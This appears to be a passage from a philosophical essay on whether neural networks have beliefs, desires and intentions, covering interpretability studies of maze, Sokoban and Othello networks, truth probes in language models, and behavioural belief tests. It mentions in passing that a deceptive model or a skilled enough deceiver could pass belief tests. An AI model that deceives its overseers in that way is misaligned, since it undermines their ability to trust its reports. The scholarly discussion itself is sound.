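A similar vector for the top right-hand corner is a better candidate for a desire. Adding it drew the mouse further into the corner, and Mini and colleagues suggest that it raises the priority of going there. But they made the vector by comparing a maze that has an open path to the far corner with one that doesn't, so adding it might work like showing the mouse an open path, which would again be closer to a belief. These experiments don't isolate what makes the mouse go for the cheese once the network has registered where it is.

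### A Sokoban player with a readable plan

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a box in the wrong corner may make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays on an 8 by 8 board with four boxes. It learned from 250 million moves. Nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure, but it has a memory and runs three rounds of calculation before each move.

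Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and was influenced by them when acting. They looked for plans with probes, small classifiers that read a given piece of information from a network's activations. One probe predicted, for each square, whether the player would step onto it later and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and which way the player would push it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had apparently computed much of this information itself.

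Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a plan, with arrows leading from boxes to targets. Several plans seem to grow at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles a short route appears first, and a longer one replaces it when the short route turns out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the player stand still for its first five moves, the probes' predictions of what it would do later became more accurate with each extra round of calculation. Bush and colleagues describe their evidence for how the network forms and evaluates plans as qualitative, and it consists largely of examples.

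The evidence that the plans influence behaviour is stronger. Bush and colleagues designed puzzles that had a short and a long solution, and the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long route. For comparison, they made edits of similar size with patterns from untrained probes. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the puzzle by the long route.

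| Layer edited | Player's path: plan edit | Player's path: random edit | Box's route: plan edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random edits varied widely between patterns, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. The clearest comparison is therefore for box routes in the third layer, where random edits hardly ever worked. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a Sokoban network of the same family in which researchers can read the plan directly from particular channels, without training a probe. This makes it less likely that the probes construct the plans.

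These states play part of the role of an intention, which Bratman and others distinguish from beliefs and desires. They fix a course of action in advance, guide the moves that carry it out, and change when the course looks bad. The predictions about boxes are also partly like beliefs, since they concern what will happen to things on the board. But they are about what the network itself will bring about, while a person also has many beliefs about things she doesn't plan to change.

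The experiments provide little evidence about desire. After a successful edit, the network still got the boxes onto the targets, only by a different route, so whatever makes it aim for the targets was still active. To find it, researchers might look for an edit that makes the network leave one target empty and plan around it.

The Sokoban player also complicates Butlin's claim about reasons. Its training was model-free, like that of the Q-learner, which has only a number for the key. But "model-free" describes how engineers built and trained the network, and the network may have learned to search ahead anyway. If so, it has a much better claim to act for reasons than the label suggests.

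### Degrees of agency or a threshold

Dung doesn't look for a single point at which agency begins. He describes a system by its position on five dimensions:

- Goal-directedness: at the low end, ascribing goals helps people to predict the system. At the high end, it chooses by combining separate representations of how good outcomes are and what actions lead to them.
- Autonomy: it starts acting without someone prompting it, and relies more on what it has learned than on what its designers put in.
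- Efficacy: it affects the world without a human carrying out its decisions.
- Planning: it has learned to do things now for the sake of later results, and can do so over long periods.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons, in the demanding sense that involves beliefs and perhaps reflection.

The Sokoban player would do fairly well on planning and autonomy. Its efficacy is low because it only moves things on a virtual board, and nothing suggests that it reflects on its reasons. Dung's account introduces mental states gradually. For the lowest degree of goal-directedness, he follows Dennett and requires only a pattern of behaviour that makes it useful to ascribe goals to the system. He requires beliefs only for intentionality.

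Some of the dimensions may not measure agency. Dung accepts that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy. It seems more natural to say that they have lost much of their ability to carry out their decisions.

In *Representation and Agency*, Shea argues for another dimension, coherence. A system whose goals keep undermining one another will achieve little, however well it calculates how to reach each of them. If we ascribe goals from behaviour, we get some coherence automatically, because incoherent behaviour would not support the ascription, but if we look for goals inside a system, we have to check for coherence separately. The maze solver's behaviour, for example, suggests two goals. Distances partly predict which one it pursues, which suggests some stable way of trading them off, but a mouse drawn to cheese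 because it looks close is not trading them off very sensibly.

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, does propose a single mark of agency, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. On this view, an agent can represent what would happen if it took an action, including actions it never takes. The definition is meant to cover both living and artificial agents, and it classifies some systems differently from Butlin's test of learning. The chess program with hand-written rules passes easily, because it works out the results of many moves that it doesn't make. Monte Carlo control seems to fail, because it stores how much reward followed an action but not what the action brought about.

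Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, also call their notion of agency minimal, but they require action to be grounded in beliefs and desires and consistent with a model of the world. Butlin's reward learners can be minimal agents without any of this, so readers can't tell from the word "minimal" whether an author thinks agents need mental states.

With a threshold like Davoody Beni's, researchers at least know what to look for. The maze experiments provide no evidence that the network represents the results of moves it doesn't make. The Sokoban player is a better candidate, because routes appear in its activations and are then replaced by others. But Bush and colleagues trained their probes to predict what the player went on to do, so a route it dropped shows up only as a wrong prediction. A more direct test would be to train a probe on where each box would have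 ended up if the player had taken the other route.

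## A network that plays Othello: looking for beliefs inside

Bush and colleagues could change the Sokoban player's route because they could find its plan inside the network and edit it. A representationalist wants similar evidence of an inner state before accepting that a network has a belief. Philosophers were arguing about whether networks could contain such states long before anyone had the tools to check for them.

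Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that networks lack the structure thought needs. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. This is easy to explain if thoughts, like sentences, have parts that the thinker can rearrange. In a network, a thought would be a pattern of activity across many units, and nothing guarantees that a network that can produce the pattern for one of these thoughts can also produce the pattern for the other. Engineers could wire a network to imitate a system of rearrangeable symbols, but Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the symbols would then explain the thinking and the network would only be the hardware.

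William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a more radical conclusion in 1990: a small network they had trained had no beliefs, and if human memory works the same way, people have none either. When people explain actions, they treat beliefs as separate items, so they can say that a woman with two reasons for taking the train acted on only one. The network learned to answer yes or no to sixteen statements such as "Dogs have fur." The same weights helped produce every answer, so no part of the network could be picked out as its belief about dogs.

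But information can be spread across a network and still be separable. Suppose a layer has only two units. A true sentence adds 1 to both activations, while a sentence about animals adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Truth and topic both affect each unit, but adding the two activations shows whether the sentence is true, because the effects of the topic cancel out. Subtracting the second from the first shows whether it is about animals. A linear probe does the same with thousands of units, multiplying each activation by a number and adding up the results. The list of multipliers is called a direction. An experimenter can also shift the activations along a direction to change one piece of information while disturbing the rest as little as possible.

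This only partly answers Ramsey and his colleagues, who were writing about stored beliefs. In a network, those would be in the weights, but probes read activations, which are more like what a person has in mind at the moment.

### The board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 by 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can flip discs that have been on the board since the start, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a given square.

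In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published an experiment with a language model they had trained only on such lists. Its only task was to predict the next move, and it was never shown a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves very reliably. When the researchers left out of the training all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, the model still predicted legal moves very reliably in games with that opening, so it had not simply memorised games.

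Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong about only 1.7% of squares, or roughly one per board. This doesn't yet show that the network represents the board. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the activations might encode only the list of moves, and a powerful probe might learn the rules during its own training and compute the board from those moves.

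To test whether the network used this information about the board, Li and colleagues changed its activations so that a disc appeared to have the other colour, and let the network continue. Its predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board, whereas they should have stayed the same if it hadn't been using the information. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce, which can't have appeared in its training.

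Neel Nanda and colleagues soon found a simpler encoding of the board. Li's probes were small neural networks, because linear probes for black and white had worked badly. Linear probes worked very well when Nanda and colleagues used them to tell whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network has to predict moves for both sides, and a legal move for either side must trap the other's discs. Tracking "mine" and "yours" lets the network use one rule for both sides instead of the two it would need with "black" and "white".

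The discovery strengthened the evidence for a board inside the network, since a linear probe can do very little calculation of its own. It also showed how easily researchers can look for the wrong thing. *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) uses the discovery to illustrate the danger of projecting human concepts onto a network. The word "mine" is also a little misleading, because the network predicts both players' moves. It means only "belonging to whoever moves next" and implies no sense of self.

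The board patterns are good candidates for something like beliefs. They can be false, as the edits show, and the network's output depends on them. They also meet Dretske's conditions, since training made the network use them because of what they correlate with. But the image classifier AlexNet met those conditions too, and the Othello network, like AlexNet, doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It learned from games of random legal moves, so it predicts which moves are legal and doesn't prefer winning ones. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, later work also suggests that it predicts moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles, which may make its behaviour look less like reasoning.

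The experiment also doesn't answer Fodor and Pylyshyn. A board has 64 squares with three possible states each, so 192 separate patterns would be enough to represent any position. No such list could cover everything a person can believe or a sentence can express, so language models are a harder and more interesting test.

### Four standards for a belief

David Chalmers argues that researchers should try to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, a project he calls propositional interpretability. Much existing research finds patterns for single concepts. We can know that a network has patterns for "warehouse" and "fire" without knowing whether it represents the warehouse as being on fire, let alone whether it wants that. Chalmers's ambitious goal is "thought logging", a running record of all the relevant attitudes in a system.

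A common objection is that a language model can't believe anything because all it does is predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what training selects for with how the trained system succeeds. Evolution selects for reproduction, and people track the truth about many things because it helped their ancestors reproduce. Similarly, a model that keeps track of what is true may predict text better. Whether any model does so is a question for experiments, and Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for answering it:

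- Accuracy: on settled questions that the model should be able to get right, the candidate state mostly matches the truth.
- Coherence: the readings fit together. A statement and its negation get opposite readings, rephrasing makes no difference, and the same method works for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works across subjects, from cities to numbers to job applicants.
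- Use: the model relies on the state, as one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

Each standard is a matter of degree. The accuracy standard is only a starting point, so it allows for false beliefs, which people do have. Someone learning an unknown language from its speakers has to assume they are mostly right about whether it is raining before she can discover that they are wrong about something else.

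Uniformity has a different status from the other standards. Herrmann and Levinstein call it pragmatic because it makes the state useful to researchers, who want to read a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answer. A model that stored truth differently for every subject would not meet this standard, but it could still track the truth. They accept that such a model would have beliefs in some sense, though not a single belief-like representation. Failing the uniformity standard is therefore weaker evidence against belief than failing the use standard.

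### The probe that stumbled over "not"

Researchers looking for beliefs in language models have mostly searched for a truth direction, a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that their probes could do this even on subjects they weren't trained on, though almost none of the statements used contained the word "not".

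In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probes for LLaMA 30b, which has 60 layers, and tested them on negated statements, such as the claim that the earth doesn't orbit the sun. About half of these statements were true, so guessing would score around 50%.

| Layer | Scientific facts | Negated facts, probe trained without negations | Negated facts, probe trained with some negations |
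|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The last column is the most damaging because its probes were trained on the same facts that the test sentences negated, and on 550 negated statements about companies, yet still did little better than chance. What they had learned to detect was therefore not truth. In the middle column, a probe that ignored "not" would be wrong about negated facts as often as it was right about the originals, and would score about 18%. The actual scores lie between that and chance, so those probes had apparently picked up a mixture of things.

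Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to find truth through coherence instead, without telling the probe which statements were true. For each statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, the probe outputs probabilities p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), and training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first part is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second part stops the probe from answering one half to everything. But a probe can also score close to zero by detecting what most people in the West believe, or what is true and easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that coherence alone is too weak to pick out belief. Accuracy alone has the same weakness, because the settled facts that researchers can use for testing are also widely believed and easy to check.

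### Two directions instead of one

Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained in 2024 why probes trained on plain statements go wrong on negated ones. Apart from a part that has nothing to do with truth, they described a statement's activations as roughly

τ (t_G + p · t_P),

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, and t_P is one whose sign depends on whether the statement contains "not".

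t_P marks whether the city is in the country, whatever the sentence says about them. "Paris is in France" is true and affirmative, so τ · p = 1. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so τ · p is again 1. For "Paris is in Italy" and "Paris is not in Italy", τ · p = −1.

A probe trained only on plain statements can't tell the two apart and learns roughly their sum, t_G + t_P. In negated statements, truth moves the activations along t_G − t_P. The probe's score for a true negated statement therefore changes by

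(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|².

If t_P is longer than t_G, this is negative and the probe classifies true negated statements as false. If the two are equally long, the probe does no better than chance.

Whether t_P or t_G is longer depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of several models, concentrating on one with 32 layers. From layer 4, a probe trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" was almost perfect on other plain statements. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probe got negated statements almost completely backwards. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third. By the middle layers, t_G dominated and the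 probe worked on both kinds of statement. It looks as if the model first computes whether the city and country match and only then factors in "not".

Depth can't be the whole explanation, though, since LLaMA 30b's probes failed in its last layers. The model itself also seems to matter. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested the hypothesis that failures on negation depend more on the model than on the probe, using models of increasing general ability. According to Poulis and colleagues, the paper's probes carried over well to simple logical changes such as negation but less well to harder sets of questions.

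Further training can also affect how well a probe separates true statements from false ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares models before and after developers trained them to act as assistants. It scores a probe by the distance between its average outputs for true and false statements, in units of their typical spread. The score is negative if the probe has the two groups the wrong way round. Probes trained on simple statements and tested on negated ones scored −1.28 and −1.43 in two models that had learned only to predict text. After the first stage of assistant training, probes trained in the same way scored +0.69 and +3.05. LLaMA 30b had no assistant training either, which may partly explain its poor results.

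The case for coherence is much better than it was in 2023, at least for negation in some models. The case for uniformity is weaker. Poulis and colleagues also tested sums and statements that require counting, such as that exactly two of five named cities are in Germany. Probes could detect the truth of these only in later layers, and truth directions found using simple facts worked poorly when the model had to calculate and keep intermediate results. A person who knows where Paris is and has just worked out that (37 + 15) − 4 is 48 believes both in the same sense, but these models don't seem to represent the truth of both in the same simple way. Herrmann and Levinstein would not regard this as final, because a method that read the right layer for each kind of statement might restore uniformity.

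The best-known evidence on use comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark. They asked models whether a statement was true, pushed the activations along the truth direction, and found that they could change the answer. This shows that the direction affects what a model says about truth, but a belief should affect much more. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry in the rain. If an experimenter moved the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, a model that used that representation as a belief should recommend something worse, perhaps a newspaper. Nobody yet has a comprehensive set of tests like this, partly because it is hard to predict what a model will do with a changed belief without knowing what else affects its output. For example, true beliefs would help both an honest model and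 a deceptive one, but the two would say different things.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

Researchers have found states that look a little like intentions by tracing how a language model gets from input to output. They replace parts of the model with a substitute that behaves nearly the same way but has far fewer units active at once, so people can often tell what each unit responds to. They then test their conclusions by intervening on the original model.

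In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, patterns for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and the line then ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". It had apparently selected a rhyme in advance and built the line towards it, although it outputs only one token at a time.

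Friedman and Duede discuss another philosopher, Williams, who tried to find out whether such states amount to intentions. Williams takes his criteria from Bratman, for whom an intention functions to make the world fit its content. It can concern the distant future, and its content can be abstract enough to leave several ways of carrying it out. Someone who forms an intention is committed to it, so they stop deliberating and don't easily reconsider. An intention also belongs to a wider system of plans.

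Williams applies these criteria to the patterns for rhyme words and to function vectors. If a prompt lists several words with their opposites, a model will continue the series. Researchers can average the model's activity on such prompts, in the parts that matter most for the task, to get a function vector. When they add this vector to the model's activity on a prompt without examples, the model may still produce opposites, so the vector seems to represent the task.

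According to Friedman and Duede, Williams finds that both kinds of state plausibly have the right function, can be abstract, and can concern the future, though only about ten tokens ahead. He is less convinced that they involve commitment, because a rhyme word that the model doesn't choose can keep influencing the line. He concludes that if these states are intentions, they are not intentions in our sense.

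Friedman and Duede object that people also have backup plans. Someone who means to catch the 8:15 train may choose a station with a bus stop as a backup, and we wouldn't call her undecided. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the model has decided either. The rival word would stay active in both cases, but they should differ in what makes the model switch to it. A model that has decided should need a good reason to switch, such as a line that can't be made to end in "rabbit", whereas an undecided model might switch after a trivial change. A single line of verse gives little opportunity to test this.

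### Representations without a settled psychology

Goldstein and Levinstein ask separately whether language models have inner representations of the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act, which nearly every theory of belief and desire also requires. They think the evidence for representations is strong but the question about dispositions is still open.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a state a representation, so Goldstein and Levinstein go through the main theories. Some theories require the state to carry information about something and affect the system's output, as the Othello patterns do. Others require the relations among inner states to mirror relations in the world. When researchers gave GPT-3, which had learned only from text, examples linking names of reds to numerical colour codes, it could then give sensible codes for blues, so it must already have had some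 record of how the colours are related. Still others require a history of selection, and Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training provides one by keeping the weights that reduce error.

Goldstein and Levinstein also reply to the worry that a text-only model never connects words to things. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a very intelligent octopus that listens in on an undersea cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' messages, but has never seen anything on land. They think the octopus will have no idea what an islander means when she describes a catapult she has just invented. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a clever enough octopus could form hypotheses about what lies behind the messages, much as physicists form hypotheses about particles they can't see. They concede that there is little direct evidence that language models form explicit hypotheses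 of this kind. Many current models also take in images, so the objection no longer applies to them in its simple form.

Goldstein and Levinstein regard instability as perhaps the most serious threat when it comes to action. Slightly different wording can lead a model to behave very differently, which makes it hard to see its outputs as many means to one end. This is a problem for both interpretivists and representationalists. If an inner state guides the output under one wording and not under another, it isn't clear that the state plays the role of a belief. Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the matter more easily. Behavioural evidence about language models is more limited than the evidence about people, but researchers can inspect every activation in a model.

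### Believing or merely accepting

Friedman and Duede doubt that complete access to the inside is so useful. They ask how a probe could distinguish believing something from merely accepting it. In Bratman's sense, accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A woman planning a garden wedding may think it will probably stay dry but still hire a tent, accepting for planning purposes that it will rain. She wouldn't hire one for a picnic for two. Her belief about the weather is the same in both cases and would change only with evidence, but what she accepts depends on the stakes.

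A state of acceptance could meet all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards reasonably well. It influences what the system does, can occur across many topics and has to be fairly consistent. A probe trained on labelled statements in a single setting would therefore respond to acceptance as readily as to belief. Philosophers tell the two apart by what happens when evidence and stakes change, so Friedman and Duede conclude that researchers should begin with a model's behaviour across many kinds of conversation.

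They support this with an example from neuroscience, where researchers needed to know what a fish was doing before they could know what to look for inside it. Weakly electric fish find their way in the dark by producing an electric field. The researchers had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that reach the whole body, but they learned only by watching the fish hunt that such signals mostly come from other fish, while prey produces local ones. When they used local signals in the laboratory, they discovered a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

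The best reply is that the context does need to vary, but an experimenter can vary it while recording activations. Suppose a language model advises drivers on whether to cross a bridge, and it has been given an inspection report that says the bridge is safe. In one version, a collapse would destroy a load of gravel, and in another it would kill a busload of children. The model's advice will probably be more cautious in the second version whether it believes or merely accepts that the bridge is safe, so the advice alone doesn't distinguish belief from acceptance. But the state behaves like a belief if the truth reading for "the bridge is safe" is the same in both versions and falls only when the inspection report gets worse, and like acceptance if the reading is lower when children are at risk.

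Friedman and Duede say that designing suitable data for such a test would be a research task of its own. That objection applies only to the experiments done so far. A harder problem is that the probe has to measure the same thing in both conversations. Poulis and colleagues found that merely instructing a model to judge whether statements are correct changes the truth direction. They also cite work showing that adding a premise before a statement changed the probe's output for that statement. The model could be responding appropriately to evidence, or this could be another case of context interfering with the probe.

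Part of the objection still holds after this reply. Researchers call a direction in a network's activations a truth direction because of the statements it separates and what happens to the output when they change it. Nothing in the direction itself marks it as being about truth. Representationalists can accept this, since they have always required an inner state to play the right part in producing behaviour. But they need to resist the further claim that looking inside adds little once the behaviour is known. Behaviour alone could not reveal that Block's machine relies on a list of conversations. Someone who watched only the Othello network's moves could not have learned whether it coded the discs by colour or by owner, because either code can produce the same moves.

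## Sixteen questions about one case: testing beliefs by behaviour

Interpretivists don't need to find a belief inside a language model to say that it has one. In *What does ChatGPT want?* (2025), a guide to what interpretivism implies for chatbots, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman define a system as having beliefs and desires if ascribing them predicts its actions well enough. It is hard to decide how good the predictions must be, since a few sensible answers prove little.

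*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) measures how good such predictions are. One of its cases is a seventy-year-old man with no high blood pressure or diabetes, who may or may not have chronic kidney disease. If a model has some degree of belief that he has the disease, that degree should affect the probability it reports, whether it recommends a test, and which bets it would accept on whether he has it. An observer who has seen some of these answers should then be able to predict the others.

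### Three ways of putting the same decision

Smolin and Wilder asked nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, sixteen questions about each case. They used 500 cases from each of three domains. The medical cases came from an American health survey. The second set came from games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The model had to judge one player using only what another player could see. The third set consisted of survey experiments in social science, where the model had to predict which of two groups would give the higher average answer.

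Three of the questions are about probability. The model gives a number, picks one of five ranges, or picks a phrase between "very unlikely" and "very likely". The other thirteen call for a decision. One of these is simply whether to screen the patient (or, in Werewolf, whether to vote the player out). The remaining twelve come in three framings, with four versions of each. For the patient, one version of each framing is:

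- Threshold: screen him if the probability that he has the disease is at least one third.
- Costs: failing to screen a sick patient is twice as costly as screening a healthy one.
- Bet: win 2 points if he has the disease and lose 1 point if he doesn't.

These are the same decision for anyone who cares only about the average result. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is positive when p is above one third. The other versions lower the threshold to 20%, 10% and 5%.

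### One number for each case

Smolin and Wilder suppose that the model has a degree of belief about each case, a number z between 0 and 1, which they infer from its answers. Without restrictions, this inference would be uninformative, because one number can encode any set of answers. In binary, for example, 0.1101 could stand for yes, yes, no, yes. McGregor and colleagues' theorem raised the same problem for goals, since any fixed behaviour is rational in some imaginary world.

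So z may affect the answers only in simple ways. Raising z can make a model more likely to act, but never less likely. The reported probability must vary around z, which puts z on the ordinary probability scale. Once z is fixed, the sixteen answers must be independent of one another, so any correlation between them must come from z.

For decisions with a stated threshold τ, or with costs or payoffs that imply one, the relationship is

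logit Pr(a = 1) = α + β[logit z − logit τ],

where a = 1 means acting and the logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The number α is a general leaning towards or against acting, and β measures how sharply the decision changes as the belief passes the threshold.

When α is 0, the odds of acting are the ratio of the odds of z to the odds of τ, raised to the power β. Suppose, with invented values, that β = 3 and τ = 1/3 (odds of 0.5). A belief of 0.6 has odds of 1.5, three times those of τ, so the odds of acting are 3³ = 27 and the probability is 27/28, or about 0.96. A belief of 0.2 has odds of 0.25, half those of τ, so the odds of acting are 1/8 and the probability is about 0.11. With β = 1, the two probabilities would be 0.75 and 0.33, and the belief would predict the model's behaviour much less well.

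### Predicting the answers that nobody has seen

Smolin and Wilder held back a fifth of the cases for testing. For these, they inferred z from the three probability answers and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, and then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models scored much lower. They acted more often as z rose, but the relationship was weak and noisy.

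Using two hidden numbers per case instead of one, or more flexible curves, did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, the reported probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive success that all the other answers gave together.

Predicting a kind of answer that the observer has never seen is harder. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two framings and predicted decisions in the third, then fitted it to two domains and predicted decisions in the third, and then predicted decisions where both the framing and the domain were new. For the most capable models, predictions based on the other decisions still ranked nearly all pairs correctly and accounted for about 60 to 80% of the variation. Predictions based on the probability answers alone were somewhat worse when the new domain was Werewolf.

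This transfer worked much less well for weaker models. Many needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow the equivalent rule. That could be risk aversion, but it means the same α and β can't work for all three framings. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such a model may still have degrees of belief but not hold them as probabilities, with each framing putting the same belief on a different scale.

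The transfer between domains matters because a simple device could pass the test within one domain. Suppose a spreadsheet calculates the risk of kidney disease from a patient's age and blood pressure and compares it with whatever threshold the user types in. Its answers to all sixteen questions would fit one number perfectly, yet few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. Unlike a capable language model, though, it couldn't answer the questions about werewolves. Three spreadsheets combined in one device would cover all three domains, so it is unclear how many domains are enough. Dennett would presumably reply, as he did about the thermostat, that there is no particular step at which a mechanism becomes a believer.

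Truth probes might respond to acceptance, which varies with the stakes, rather than to belief. Varying the stakes also helps with this problem. In these experiments a missed case was between two and nineteen times as bad as a false alarm. For the strongest models, one z accounted for the decisions across that range, so in this respect z behaves like a belief.

### Beliefs that depend on the reasoning so far

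A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and that reasoning can differ each time it is asked the same question. Smolin and Wilder used this variation to test whether a belief belongs to the model as a whole or to a single running instance. They gave two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, 30 cases from each domain. For each case, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning, then continued from each piece five times, giving a probability each time.

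About half of the variation in the probabilities for a given case was associated with which piece of reasoning the answer followed. For example, one piece of reasoning might focus on the man's age and lead to five answers near 30%, while another focuses on his healthy weight and leads to five answers near 15%. If the belief belonged entirely to the model, answers that followed the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that followed different reasoning.

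The decisions showed a similar pattern. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning were usually better at predicting other answers after the same reasoning than answers after different reasoning, but they often helped predict those too. Instances of one model therefore seem to start with similar beliefs and then diverge as they reason. The finding comes from two models, and half of the variation may be a small amount if the answers vary little. But if it holds more widely, the question of what "the model" believes about a patient may have no exact answer until an instance has finished reasoning.

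### Does other evidence of incoherence conflict with this?

By contrast, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, found that models often failed to bet in line with their stated confidence. They measured how confident seven models were about future events, then had the models bet on the same events at prediction-market prices. If a model gives an event a probability of 80% and the market gives it 60%, the model should bet on the event. No model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its stated confidence favoured, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time. All but one of the models had consistently picked the right side when betting on a fair coin, so the task itself was not too hard.

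The models saw the market price only when they bet. A sensible forecaster would treat that price as evidence, but moving an estimate part of the way towards it doesn't change which side to bet on. Someone who lowers their estimate from 80% to 65% should still bet on the event at a price of 60%. Updating on the price can explain why some bets were small, but not why so many were on the wrong side.

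Pal and colleagues suspect that two explanations are each partly true. Their methods of measuring confidence may be poor, since different methods gave different degrees of consistency, or the models may have no fixed confidence to measure. One of the methods reads confidence from a one-letter answer that the model gives without reasoning, and the experiment with instances suggests that a belief can change a lot once the model starts reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had their models reason before every answer, and their strongest models were also much newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest that Pal and colleagues tested. The two results are therefore compatible, but the earlier one shows that an answer given without reasoning can easily misrepresent what a model will do.

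A reported probability can also be incomplete. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of disease for two patients but diagnoses it in only one of them, and patients like the one it diagnosed turn out to be ill more often. Its decision then reflects information that its reported probability left out. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang, Wilder and colleagues (2026) looked for such information in four diagnostic tasks. They tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and found some in all sixteen combinations of task and model. Adding the decision to the reported probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 15% for Llama and about 5 or 6% for the others.

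This tests whether the reported number is the belief the model acts on. Smolin and Wilder instead infer the belief from all the answers, so a slightly incomplete report doesn't count against the model. Both papers suggest that the best models' reports are good but imperfect summaries of what they act on.

Studies of whether models obey the rules of probability measure something different. If a model gives an event a 62% chance in one conversation and gives its opposite 41% in another, it breaks the rules, because the two should add up to 100%. But both answers fit a belief of about 60%, and that number might predict the model's decisions very well. Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) examine inconsistencies of this general kind in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models often break such rules between conversations, while the stronger models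 mostly follow them within a single conversation.

Some of these inconsistencies are also small. A bookmaker could sell the model in the example two tickets, one for 62 pence that pays £1 if the event happens and one for 41 pence that pays £1 if it doesn't. He would make 3 pence whatever happened. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to stock market forecasts by GPT-OSS-120B. Over 100 sets of forecasts, the profit averaged about 0.2% of the money staked, and it reached 1% in only six. This kind of coherence may also improve with capability. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* finds that larger and more capable models come closer to updating on evidence as the theorem requires, even when they have been trained only to predict text.

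None of these tests can prove that a model has a belief. Yamin and colleagues showed that a model passes their test exactly when it behaves, on the cases tested, like some roughly rational agent who holds the reported belief. They describe passing as closer to failing to disprove the belief than to proving it, because a skilled enough deceiver could also pass. Block's machine could pass too, if its list of conversations included all sixteen questions about every case. Smolin and Wilder studied only single decisions about yes-or-no matters, which leaves open whether a belief would predict what a model does over a long task.

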